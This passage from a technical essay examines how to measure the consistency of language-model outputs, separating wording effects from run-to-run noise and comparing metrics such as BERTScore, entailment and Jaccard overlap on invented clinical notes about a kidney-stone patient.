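Even with perfect paraphrases, running each one once isn't enough. Suppose a tester counts how many facts from the transcript appear in each note about Russell. With invented figures, say that the average count differs between wordings with a variance of 4, and that runs of any one wording vary around its average with a variance of 9. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

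$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}} = 4 + 9 = 13.$$

A tester who tries many paraphrases once each will therefore see a variance of about 13. More than two-thirds of that variance would have appeared even with identical wording, so it can't all be attributed to the paraphrasing.

Repeating each paraphrase k times and averaging the counts shrinks the run-to-run part. With ten runs per paraphrase, the variance of the averages is

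$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{k} = 4 + \frac{9}{10} = 4.9.$$

The tester can estimate the remaining 0.9 from the spread among runs of the same paraphrase, then subtract it to get the 4 that comes from the wording.

Barrie and colleagues ran each paraphrase only once per item, so their inter-prompt scores combine variation from wording with variation between runs. They can be interpreted only alongside the intra-prompt score for the same task. An alpha of 0.75 across paraphrases shows almost no effect of wording if repeated runs of one prompt have an alpha of 0.78, but a large effect if those runs have an alpha of 0.98. The researchers' software can run each paraphrase more than once, but it pools the runs into a single score, which still doesn't separate the two kinds of variation.

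One way around the problem is to switch off sampling. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) has the model answer each paraphrase at effectively temperature 0 and counts any remaining disagreement as an effect of wording. This takes little compute, but the server's arithmetic can still vary, and near-ties distort the result. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49. The answer at temperature 0 flips, although users at the normal temperature would hardly notice a difference. If the probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the temperature-0 answer stays the same, but those users would see "no" nine times as often.

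Bellibatlu and colleagues put each item to a model four times, twice with each of two wordings. To separate the effect of rewording from the noise of repetition, they compared agreement between wordings with agreement between repeats, using 880 items and 25 models. Agreement was lower between wordings than between repeats on all four tasks. The gap was largest when models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest gap.

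This comparison has a weakness, which a yes-or-no question makes easy to see. If the model answers "yes" with probability $p_A$ under one wording and $p_B$ under the other, then on average

$$\text{agreement between repeats} - \text{agreement between wordings} = (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

A model that always answers "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second has a gap of 1, the largest possible. If noise makes it answer "yes" 60% of the time to the first and 40% to the second, repeats agree 52% of the time and different wordings 48%. The gap shrinks to 0.04, and the model looks insensitive to wording when it is actually erratic. Bellibatlu and colleagues observed this in one model, which appeared less sensitive to wording inside an agent program than through a direct connection because agreement between its repeats had collapsed. They therefore don't interpret a result if agreement between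 repeats is below 0.90.

Repeating a prompt sometimes changes the output far less than rewording it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. When the researchers repeated the same request ten times, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09. When they reworded the robot's instruction, it was 0.52. The variances are roughly 0.008 and 0.27, so nearly all of the variation across paraphrases came from the wording. Running each paraphrase once would have led to the right conclusion, but the researchers could only know that because they had also measured the repeats.

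The same calculation can include the choice of model. Kishore simulated the grading of 120 short texts by three models, with four versions of the prompt and five runs of each. For any one model and prompt, alpha across the runs was between 0.91 and 0.94. When both prompts and models were counted as sources of error, the share of variance in single scores that reflected real differences between the texts was 0.74. Most of that drop comes from the models. If the model stays fixed and only the prompt varies, Kishore's variances give about 0.84. Because the data are simulated, they show how scores can be highly repeatable across runs but much less consistent across prompts and models, but not how large the difference is in practice.

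### Fixed templates and free requests

A hospital whose software sends the same template with every transcript mainly needs to know the intra-prompt stability, which Carandang and colleagues measured. Clinicians there never see the notes that another wording would have produced. In the invented example, their notes have a variance of 9. The wording still has an effect, but it is constant. The chosen template might consistently produce notes with two more facts than the average template, or two fewer.

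Repeated runs can't reveal that shift. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about automatic grading. Scoring the same answers again with the same prompt measures only sampling noise, but everyone who deploys a grader commits to one wording, which affects the scores. The hospital should therefore test other wordings before it settles on a template, and again whenever someone edits it.

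People on a chat website phrase their requests freely and usually read one reply, so both sources of variance affect what they get, and 13 is the right total for them. The careless reader was wrong only about what explains it. That mistake matters when someone tries to reduce the variance, because giving every user the same template would remove the 4 that comes from rewording and leave the 9 that appears even when the prompt is repeated exactly.

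It is reasonable to start with either test. Barrie and colleagues recommend starting with repeated runs and testing paraphrases only if the runs agree well. Repeated runs use the same wording, so researchers don't have to show that different wordings are equivalent. Differences between paraphrases are also hard to interpret if the same prompt keeps producing different labels. If the runs agree poorly, the researcher can clarify the criteria, look for ambiguous items or try a better model before testing any paraphrases.

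The case for starting with paraphrases is that prompts often pass the repeated-run test, so the tester learns little from a pass. Ten paraphrases run once each take no more calls than ten runs of one prompt, and their outputs are subject to both sources of variation. If those outputs agree closely, both sources must be small and the tester can stop. Otherwise, the tester has to repeat some of the paraphrases to find out why. Kishore's simulation also supports varying the prompt for anyone who wants dependable scores and not just a diagnosis. Running one model and prompt five times raised the figure of 0.74 only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

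Paraphrases are the better first test when users write their own requests or the developer hasn't chosen a prompt yet. Once the developer has settled on a template, it is better to start with repeated runs, because they reproduce the variation its users will see.

### Both tests on generated text

Few studies have measured both kinds of stability on generated text, and those few have mostly used short pieces or lists rather than clinical notes or research reports. The closest to a full test is an experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on how similar different models' outputs are. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 open-ended requests, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a short essay. They then collected 20 responses to every original and paraphrase from each of 42 models, for a total of 126,000 texts.

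The study measured similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the maximum. Responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, while responses to the original and to its paraphrases averaged 0.781. The second figure also includes run-to-run variation, so rewording added only the difference of 0.04, and most of the variation occurred without it. The labelling studies found the reverse. It is hard to say what 0.04 means for a reader, though, because a score of this kind mostly reflects shared themes. In one example, the responses all compared time to a river however the request was worded. The score might barely change if a clinical note gave a different dose.

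Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the variance between prompts from the variance among repeated runs of the same prompt. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each, and scored the lists for originality and number of ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
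|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remaining variance arose because some prompts suited some models better than others. The split in variance depends heavily on what the researchers measured. Comparing two prompts by the number of ideas in one response to each would mostly capture noise.

However, the 36.4% doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because five of the ten prompts used real strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Four made minor changes to the baseline, such as synonyms, a different order or spelling mistakes, and scored about the same as the baseline for originality. But when one of these four told the models not to use titles or colons, they produced fewer ideas and repeated themselves more.

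Wording can also affect how much the runs vary, which the simple sum of 4 and 9 leaves out. Thureck and colleagues found that GPT-4o's code varied less between runs when the problems were in a consistent format, especially JSON. Intra-prompt stability therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a figure for one template may not hold for another. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for the close reading of generated prose, has one mode that repeats a prompt up to 20 times and another that tries variations of it. Using only the second would again mix variation caused by rewording with variation between runs.

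The largest effect of rewording on generated text comes from a system that searches before it answers. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compares lists of recommendations by their overlap, the same measure the survey of AI search used for lists of sources. Reruns of the same prompt overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61. Cosmetic changes, such as swapping in synonyms, lowered the overlap to 0.288. For two lists of ten, that is a drop from about seven shared items to four or five. Paraphrases that added a constraint, such as a region, lowered it to 0.135, but a request with a new constraint ought to get a different answer. Some of the cosmetic effect may come from the search, since different words can bring up different pages before the model writes anything.

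## How is agreement between long texts scored?

Methods for scoring a pair of long texts range from checking that every character matches to comparing the claims the texts make. Three very short invented notes about Russell's kidney stone show how much the choice matters:

- Run A: "Right-sided abdominal pain. CT shows a kidney stone. No hydronephrosis. Urine culture ordered. Oxycodone 5 mg prescribed."
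- Run B: "Right-sided abdominal pain. CT shows a kidney stone. No hydronephrosis. Urine culture ordered."
- Run C: "Right-sided abdominal pain. CT shows a kidney stone. No hydronephrosis. Oxycodone 15 mg prescribed."

Hydronephrosis is swelling of the kidney that happens when urine can't drain. Run A records five facts, all in the transcript. Run B omits the fifth, the prescription. Run C omits the fourth, the urine culture, and changes the dose in the fifth. Only notes A and C contradict each other, and a useful score should make that pair stand out.

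### Identical text

The strictest measure is the consistency rate, the percentage of pairs whose texts are the same character for character. For k runs on one input, Carandang and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{consistency rate} = \frac{\text{number of identical pairs}}{\binom{k}{2}} \times 100.$$

Runs A, B and C make three pairs. The two notes in each pair differ, so the rate is 0%. It would also be 0% if the notes differed only in punctuation.

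A high rate of exact matches is much more informative, because two identical notes must give the same dose, and none of the looser methods can guarantee that. Carandang and colleagues suggest that a score for similarity of meaning might be enough alone to measure intra-prompt stability, because theirs stayed high even for models that never repeated a text exactly. That would be safe only if the score fell when the dose changed.

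### Shared words

Word-overlap scores give partial credit for the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that two texts share. Researchers normally use them to compare a generated text with a reference. Precision is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the generated text. BLEU, developed for machine translation, is based on precision. It usually combines scores for sequences of one to four words and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, has versions that compare single words, pairs of words, or the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

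Neither of two runs is the reference, so it makes sense to combine precision P and recall R in a way that treats both texts alike:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Run A has 17 words, counting "right-sided" as one, and B has 13, all of which are also in A. Precision is therefore 13/13, recall is 13/17, and F1 is 0.87. A and C also share 13 words, but C has 14, so their F1 is 0.84. B and C share ten words, so their F1 is 0.74. A and C contradict each other but score higher than B and C because "oxycodone", "mg" and "prescribed" all count as matches even though the dose is wrong.

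Suppose a fourth run copied A and changed only "5" to "15". It would share 16 of 17 words with A and score 0.94. If the fourth run instead kept the right dose but ended with "I have given him 5 mg of oxycodone", it would score 0.84. Word overlap would give the tripled dose a higher score than the harmless rewording.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning. Overlap scores also give a lot of weight to common words. In an experiment on image captions in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020), removing the word "a" cut BLEU by 53.8%. Removing "people" does more damage to a caption's meaning, but the scores penalised it less because "a" is much more frequent.

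### Matching words by meaning

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. It relies on an encoder, a language model that turns each token of a text into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "stone" gets a different one in "kidney stone" than in "stone wall". The software compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Each token then keeps only its best match, and the software averages these. With x and y as the two texts and all vectors scaled to length 1,

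$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{y_j \in y} \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y} \max_{x_i \in x} \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j.$$

The final score is again F1. Swapping the texts swaps P and R but leaves F1 unchanged, which suits a comparison between two runs.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with some invented similarities. Say that identical words match at 1, that "5" matches "15" at 0.9, and that a word with no real counterpart still finds a partner at 0.8. (Identical words would actually match at slightly less than 1 where their contexts differ.) For A and B, every word in B has a perfect match, while the four words of A's last sentence get 0.8 each:

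$$P = 1, \qquad R = \frac{13 + 4 \times 0.8}{17} = 0.953, \qquad F_1 = 0.976.$$

The same calculation gives 0.976 for A and C, and 0.948 for B and C. Missing sentences account for nearly all of the lost score. A and C contradict each other on the dose of an opioid, but they score as high as two notes that differ by one omission.

The changed dose barely affects the score, for two reasons. First, an encoder learns its vectors from the contexts in which words appear, and "5" and "15" both appear before "mg", so their vectors are probably close. Second, the score is an average over all the tokens. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) built the dataset that contains Russell's consultation, and they report in *Aci-bench* that its expert notes average 490 tokens. In a note of that length, a match of 0.9 instead of 1 for one token lowers the score by 0.0002. Even a match of 0 would lower it by only 0.002,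 apart from the effect of small shifts in the vectors of neighbouring words.

BERTScore can optionally give rarer tokens more weight, but this may not help. The weight is the negative natural logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain the token. If half the notes contain a "5", its weight is 0.69, while a word found in one note out of a hundred has a weight of 4.6.

### Numbers, negation and missing text

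Tests on related models suggest that numbers are a weakness. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that represent a whole sentence as a single vector. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the two possible answers give the same investor a 20% stake or a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This doesn't measure BERTScore directly, which compares tokens rather than whole sentences. The task is also harder than noticing a changed number, because the model has to work out which number meets the condition. But the result gives little reason to trust this kind of model with doses.

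Negation is a similar problem, and it is very common in notes. "No hydronephrosis" and "hydronephrosis" call for different treatment. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several experiments in which BERTScore and similar measures stayed high after a sentence was negated. Opposites cause the same problem. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translated text that expresses feelings, BERTScore still averaged 0.85 for sentences with one critical error, such as a word replaced by its opposite.

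In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged good texts in many ways, including by negating sentences, and they don't list negation among BERTScore's failures. However, a measure passed their test if its average score fell at all as the damage increased. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding if negation lowers BERTScore, but by much less than a reader would think it should.

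Retraining a sentence encoder can make it much more sensitive to negation but barely more sensitive to replaced numbers. Anschütz and colleagues retrained one on pairs of negated and paraphrased sentences. On a benchmark of translation errors, its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but its sensitivity to replaced numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02.

BERTScore failed one of He and colleagues' tests. When they cut off the ends of news summaries, recall fell but precision rose, and F1 didn't drop. They think this is because different summaries of an article tend to be more alike at the start than at the end. BERTScore passed the same test on translations, probably because those texts were nearly identical to their references. Two runs that differ only by a missing last section are more like the translations, so their F1 would probably fall. For runs that vary more, precision and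 recall are worth reporting as well, as the researchers advise.

### Length limits and the narrow scale

Long notes may not fit into the encoder. PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the documentation for the standard software, states that BERT, RoBERTa and similar encoders take at most 512 tokens, two of which are markers. The software cuts off anything after the 510th token, so two notes that differ only after that point will get a perfect score. The plan and prescriptions usually come near the end of a note, which makes them the parts most likely to be cut off.

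Notes that average 490 tokens can still exceed the limit, because about half could be longer than average and encoders often split medical words into several pieces. Yim and colleagues therefore divided each note into four parts and calculated BERTScore for each part separately. Another solution is to use an encoder built for longer texts. *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023) lists support for two of these, Longformer and BigBird, though the default for English is still RoBERTa-large. Scores from different encoders aren't comparable, so the software prints a code that identifies the settings, and its developers ask researchers to report it.

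The scale can also mislead. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, but three of BERTScore's creators note in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that scores from RoBERTa-large often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. They therefore offer a rescaled version,

$$\hat{X} = \frac{X - b}{1 - b},$$

where X is the raw score and b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. In PyPI's example, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759. Working backwards, b must be about 0.83, so two unrelated sentences typically score 0.83 before rescaling.

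Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but adds no information. It keeps all pairs in the same order, and a difference that was too small to notice before stays tiny. But it can change a reader's impression. Carandang and colleagues used the version of BERTScore distributed by the AI company Hugging Face, and all twelve of their models scored above 96% for agreement between runs. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score* lists rescaling as off by default and RoBERTa-large as the default encoder for English. If the researchers kept those settings, rescaling would turn 96% into about 76%.

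### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two texts that entail each other have the same meaning, however different their wording. A model trained to classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither can test for this. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a version of RoBERTa this way to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that groups answers by meaning.

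Checking entailment in both directions shows how two runs differ. Run A entails run B because everything in B is also in A, but B doesn't entail A because it never mentions oxycodone. This one-way result is typical of an omission. B and C don't entail each other, since each has a fact that the other lacks, but they could both be true. A and C contradict each other if "Oxycodone 5 mg" and "Oxycodone 15 mg" refer to the same prescription, and entailment is the first of these methods to single out this dangerous pair.

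For whole notes, the two-way test is nearly as strict as the consistency rate, because it fails when each note has even one detail the other lacks, and real notes nearly always do. Checking one sentence at a time is more informative. Run B supports four of A's five sentences, and A supports all four of B's, so the two fractions average 0.90. The average is 0.68 for A and C and 0.75 for B and C. The tester can count contradictions separately.

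Sentence-level checks also help with length. An entailment model has to read both texts together, so two full notes would rarely fit into RoBERTa's 512 tokens. Even one sentence and a full note may be too much, in which case the tester has to pick out the relevant passage first. The number of checks grows quickly. With ten notes of about 49 sentences, the average in Yim and colleagues' dataset, checking every sentence against every other note takes

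$$45 \times 2 \times 49 = 4{,}410$$

checks for a single transcript, or about 494,000 for all 112.

The accuracy of the score depends on the model that judges entailment. The model needs to recognise that "positive CVA tenderness on the right", which is how Russell's doctor records pain over the kidney, supports "tender over the right kidney". It also needs to handle negation, which has been difficult for such models, so several research groups have built training data for it, as Anschütz and colleagues describe.

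### Extracting claims and comparing the sets

Another approach is to break each note into atomic claims, single statements that someone could check, and compare the resulting sets. The Jaccard index is the overlap measure from the survey of AI search, shared items divided by distinct items:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Runs A and B contain five distinct claims between them and share four, so J = 0.8. A and C share three of six, so J = 0.5; "oxycodone 5 mg" and "oxycodone 15 mg" count as different claims. B and C share three of five, so J = 0.6.

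| Pair | Identical | Word overlap | BERTScore (invented similarities) | Entailment | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 0.87 | 0.976 | A entails B | 0.8 |
| A and C | No | 0.84 | 0.976 | Contradiction | 0.5 |
| B and C | No | 0.74 | 0.948 | Neither | 0.6 |

The contradictory pair has the lowest Jaccard score, but that depends on how finely the claims are divided. If the extraction splits the prescription into "oxycodone prescribed" and "the dose is 5 mg", A and C share four of seven claims (0.57), while B and C share three of six (0.50). The contradictory pair no longer scores lowest, although none of the notes have changed. The extraction instructions therefore need to be set before the test and kept the same for all runs.

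The index also treats all claims as equally important, and a contradiction has the same effect as two unrelated extra facts. If two notes of 40 claims differ only in one dose, J is 39/41, or 0.951. If one note instead leaves out two minor details, J is 38/40, or 0.950. It is better to list contradictions separately, because the score doesn't distinguish them from minor omissions.

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) applied this kind of comparison to much longer texts. They gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times and received reports with a median length of 5,292 words. One language model extracted the named entities, such as organisations, hacking groups and software products. Another merged different names for the same entity, in three rounds with a vote. The median Jaccard index over the 45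 pairs of reports was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses.

The reports had a median of 162 distinct entities. Two sets of that size with an index of 0.12 share about 35 entities, or 21% of each set.

The score also depends on the kind of item. Countries and hacking groups recurred much more often than security products or techniques, probably because there are fewer well-known ones to choose from. Two reports can also mention the same entities but make opposite claims about them, so entity overlap is a weaker test than claim overlap.

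Extraction can also introduce errors. Pykälä and Kaski noticed that their software sometimes merged different versions of a product and sometimes kept them apart, and they didn't fully audit this step. A tester can check for such errors by running the extraction twice on the same text. If the two sets of claims have an index of only 0.9, the pipeline would make even identical notes look different. The index also needs a rule for empty sets. Pykälä and Kaski set J to 0 when neither report contains any items of a given type. Two clinical notes that both list no allergies would then count as completely disagreeing in that category, so a tester might prefer to set J to 1 or leave the category out.

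Simpler methods of extraction can miss details that matter to clinicians. Yim and colleagues' MEDCON score uses a medical dictionary to identify the concepts in each note, then compares the sets of concepts. It covers drugs and disorders but not doses, so "oxycodone 5 mg" matches "oxycodone 15 mg". It also doesn't record whether a note affirms or denies a condition, so "no hydronephrosis" matches "hydronephrosis".

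### Comparing with notes on other patients

A similarity of 0.97 between two notes about Russell is hard to interpret without knowing how similar his notes are to other patients' notes. Clinical notes share headings, stock phrases and much of their vocabulary. The baseline for rescaling BERTScore doesn't account for this overlap, because it comes from random sentences rather than random clinical notes.

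An experiment by Yim and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. For each new consultation, they found the most similar one in their training data and simply handed back that other patient's note. They then compared both this note and one written by GPT-4 with the expert's note for the right patient. These are the results for one of their test sets, with all scores out of 100:

| Part of the note | BERTScore, other patient's note | BERTScore, GPT-4's note | MEDCON, other patient's note | MEDCON, GPT-4's note |
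|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and symptoms | 72.1 | 63.3 | 23.0 | 44.3 |
| Physical examination | 74.6 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 42.6 |
| Test results | 66.2 | 68.3 | 8.9 | 26.7 |
| Assessment and plan | 70.4 | 64.3 | 24.7 | 42.4 |

In three of the four parts, the note about the wrong person had a higher BERTScore than GPT-4's note. The wrong person's note came from the same dataset as the expert's and shared its style, whereas GPT-4 had only a one-sentence instruction. When the notes were compared by their medical concepts, GPT-4's scored much higher. The experiment compares notes with a reference rather than with other runs, but in both cases a high BERTScore can come largely from shared style.

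Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement between labels for chance, can correct for this too. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, use the same formula, $1 - \hat{D}_o/\hat{D}_e$, with any measure of distance between two texts. Here $\hat{D}_o$ is the average distance between texts for the same input, and $\hat{D}_e$ is the average distance between texts for different inputs. With BERTScore, the distance can be 1 minus the score. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the average distance is 0.03 between runs on the same patient and 0.15 between notes on different patients. Then

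$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.03}{0.15} = 0.80.$$

If notes on different patients were only 0.06 apart, the same distance of 0.03 between runs would give an alpha of 0.50. The raw similarity between runs is 0.97 in both cases.

This has the same form as rescaling, but the baseline is notes on other patients instead of random sentences. In the first example, b is 0.85, and (0.97 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) is again 0.80. Rescaling the scores beforehand does not change alpha, because it multiplies both distances by the same factor.

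The correction matters less for claims, since notes on different patients rarely share many. The three kidney-stone notes have an average Jaccard index of 0.63, and so an average distance of 0.37. If notes on different patients had an average index of 0.05, alpha would be 0.61, close to the uncorrected 0.63.

Alpha depends on which patients are in the test. Notes from a clinic that treats only kidney stones resemble each other more than notes from a general practice do, so $\hat{D}_e$ is smaller and alpha is lower, even if the model is equally repeatable in both places. Alpha also depends on the distance measure. For one set of translations by human volunteers, Braylan and colleagues got an alpha of 0.45 with BERTScore, 0.28 with a simple count of edits and 0.18 with BLEU. The usual thresholds for labels, such as 0.8, therefore don't apply to long texts.

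Braylan and colleagues also object that alpha uses only averages. They give two invented datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In the first, same-item distances overlap heavily with distances between different items, and in the second they hardly overlap. Their alternative, σ, is the share of same-item distances that are smaller than about 95% of the distances between different items. It is 0.26 for the first dataset and 0.98 for the second.

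σ is a lenient test for repeated runs. A note that gives Russell 15 mg of oxycodone is still much closer to his other notes than to a note about somebody's knee, so it would easily pass. Alpha puts the score on a more meaningful scale, but it still misses differences in dose if the underlying distance ignores them.

### From many pairs to one number

Ten runs give 45 pairwise scores for each input. To combine them, Wu and colleagues average each response's similarity to all the others, then average the results to get one score for the prompt. With the Jaccard values, run A gets 0.65, run B 0.70 and run C 0.55, for an overall average of 0.63. The run averages show that C differs most from the others, so a clinician would know which note to read first. Wu and colleagues caution that none of the automatic measures they tried came very close to human ratings of sameness.

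Carandang and colleagues take the median score over the pairs of notes for each transcript, then the median of those results over all transcripts. A few outliers have little effect on a median, which is usually an advantage, but in a safety test the outliers may be the values that matter. Suppose seven of ten notes are identical and give the correct dose of 5 mg, while the other three are identical to each other and say 15 mg. The seven notes form 21 identical pairs and the three form another 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs are identical. Because that is more than half, the median score is perfect even though three of the ten notes have the wrong dose.

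This problem appears in the results for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested. Its median consistency rate was 80% and its median BERTScore was 100%. With ten runs, a rate of 80% means that nine notes were identical and one was different. The median BERTScore for such a transcript is 100% whatever the tenth note contains.

Taking a second median over 112 transcripts can hide more, because up to 55 of them could have a lower score without changing the result. Carandang and colleagues also report an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) of zero for this model, so at least about three-quarters of the transcripts must have had a median of 100%. The scores of up to a quarter of the transcripts remain unknown.

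Using the mean instead of the median doesn't help if the score for each pair barely changes when the texts disagree. In the example with three wrong doses, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, but if each loses 0.0002 in BERTScore, the mean is still 0.9999. The lowest pair score is more likely to reveal a single bad run, but it tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it can only be compared between tests with the same k. It may also reflect a harmless omission rather than a dangerous change.

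Counting contradictions avoids both difficulties with averages. For each transcript, the tester records whether any two runs contradict each other on a dose, a diagnosis or another detail chosen in advance. The tester then reports the share of transcripts with a contradiction. In the example, Russell's transcript would count as a failure, and the tester could see that the dose is 5 mg in seven notes and 15 mg in three.

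## What can human judgement supply as a standard?

Counting contradictions already relies on human judgement, because somebody has to decide beforehand to count a changed dose but not a changed heading. Readers can also measure stability directly by judging whether two outputs mean the same thing. Experts can write a reference text, list the facts an output should contain, or grade an output's quality. These methods measure stability only when the tester applies them to every run and compares the results.

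### Readers who compare two outputs

Wu and colleagues define consistency by how similar people think the responses are, so they judge an automatic score by its agreement with readers. To measure that agreement, they took 50 questions about short stories from a research dataset and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They divided these 100 prompts among three small open-weight models and collected ten responses to each prompt. 2,976 online participants each rated the similarity of five pairs of responses on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each distinct pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

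Rank correlations between the readers' ratings and four automatic scores ranged from 0.71 for BERTScore to 0.75 for the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents a whole text as one vector. A rank correlation of 1 means that the ratings and the score put the pairs in the same order. When each response's similarity to the other nine was averaged, the encoder's correlation with the readers was about 0.80. Because a rank correlation depends only on order, a score can correlate this strongly with the ratings even if it gives nearly every pair a value between 0.95 and 0.99.

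The scores matched readers less well on real users' prompts. For Llama's responses, the encoder's correlation with readers was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the real prompts. Wu and colleagues don't identify the cause, but length may be part of it. Llama's answers about the stories averaged 19 tokens, while Mistral's replies to real prompts averaged 134 and had a correlation of only 0.51. This comparison mixes models and kinds of prompt, so it only hints at an effect of length. Responses across the study averaged 53 tokens, about a ninth of the length of an expert's note in Russell's dataset. The study therefore can't show how well automatic scores match readers on whole notes, but the lower correlation for longer responses suggests the match may be worse.

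The readers also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, and the researchers calculated it after dropping the extreme ratings, so agreement among the raw ratings was probably lower. Disagreement of this kind limits how well any automatic score can do, because a score can't predict noise. In classical test theory, the highest correlation that a perfect score could reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Averaging n raters who each have reliability r gives

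$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

If alpha is a fair estimate of r, three averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.89 and the ceiling is about 0.94. If r were 0.5, the ceiling would still be 0.87. Rater noise therefore explains only part of the shortfall at 0.75, so the scores must also be missing something that readers notice.

Readers' judgements are a good standard for sameness only if the readers know which differences matter. Wu and colleagues left out coding questions because their participants might not have had the background to rate the answers. Clinical notes raise the same problem, since a member of the public could reasonably call two of Russell's notes nearly identical when one prescribes 5 mg of oxycodone and the other 15 mg.

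### An expert's note as the reference

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined how far experts' notes can be trusted as references. The researchers, who also carried out the earlier census of commercial note-writing products, work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. They audited ACI-Bench, which contains Russell's consultation, and PriMock57, a set of British primary care consultations. Both are public datasets of role-played consultations with clinicians' notes. A language model compared each note with its transcript and listed the discrepancies, marking as "material" any that could change how someone understands or manages the patient's condition.

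All 45 usable ACI-Bench notes and all 53 usable PriMock57 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 7.1 and 10.7 per note respectively. In one case, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The appendix gives good reasons not to rely on the 100% figure. A single model did the auditing, using a strict rubric. PriMock57's notes are also brief by design, so the doctor may have chosen to leave out many of the "missing" facts. Fox and colleagues found in their census of commercial products that strictness can change such results enormously.

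Missing facts made up 185 of the 320 material discrepancies in ACI-Bench and 310 of the 566 in PriMock57. Another 42 in ACI-Bench and 60 in PriMock57 were statements that the transcript didn't support, though they may describe things the clinician saw rather than heard. Excluding both types leaves 2.1 material discrepancies per note in ACI-Bench and 3.7 in PriMock57. These are outright errors and guesses recorded as certainties, which are harder to explain as differences in style.

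Human reviewers found problems in the PriMock57 notes too, though fewer. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues asked five general practitioners to listen to all 57 consultations and correct five notes for each. One of the five was the consulting doctor's own note, but the reviewers didn't know that. They found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per doctor's note.

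Some of those errors are debatable. A more experienced clinician rechecked two of the notes. The reviewers were right about one, in which the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, although the patient had mentioned only one child. In the other, they had marked conditions that the doctor had inferred from the conversation, but the senior clinician saw nothing wrong with the note. Moramarco and colleagues conclude that the task may not have a single correct answer.

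Notes from real clinics have similar gaps. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits in the US veterans' health system with the clinicians' notes. It found that 31 notes accurately reflected the conversation about problems the patient raised, but only 21 did so for problems the clinician raised.

These findings further weaken the measure that Carandang and colleagues call correctness, which is similarity to an expert's note. Similarity to a reference also indicates stability only loosely. If two runs each contain 80% of the reference's facts, they could have anywhere from 60% to 80% of those facts in common.

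### More than one reference

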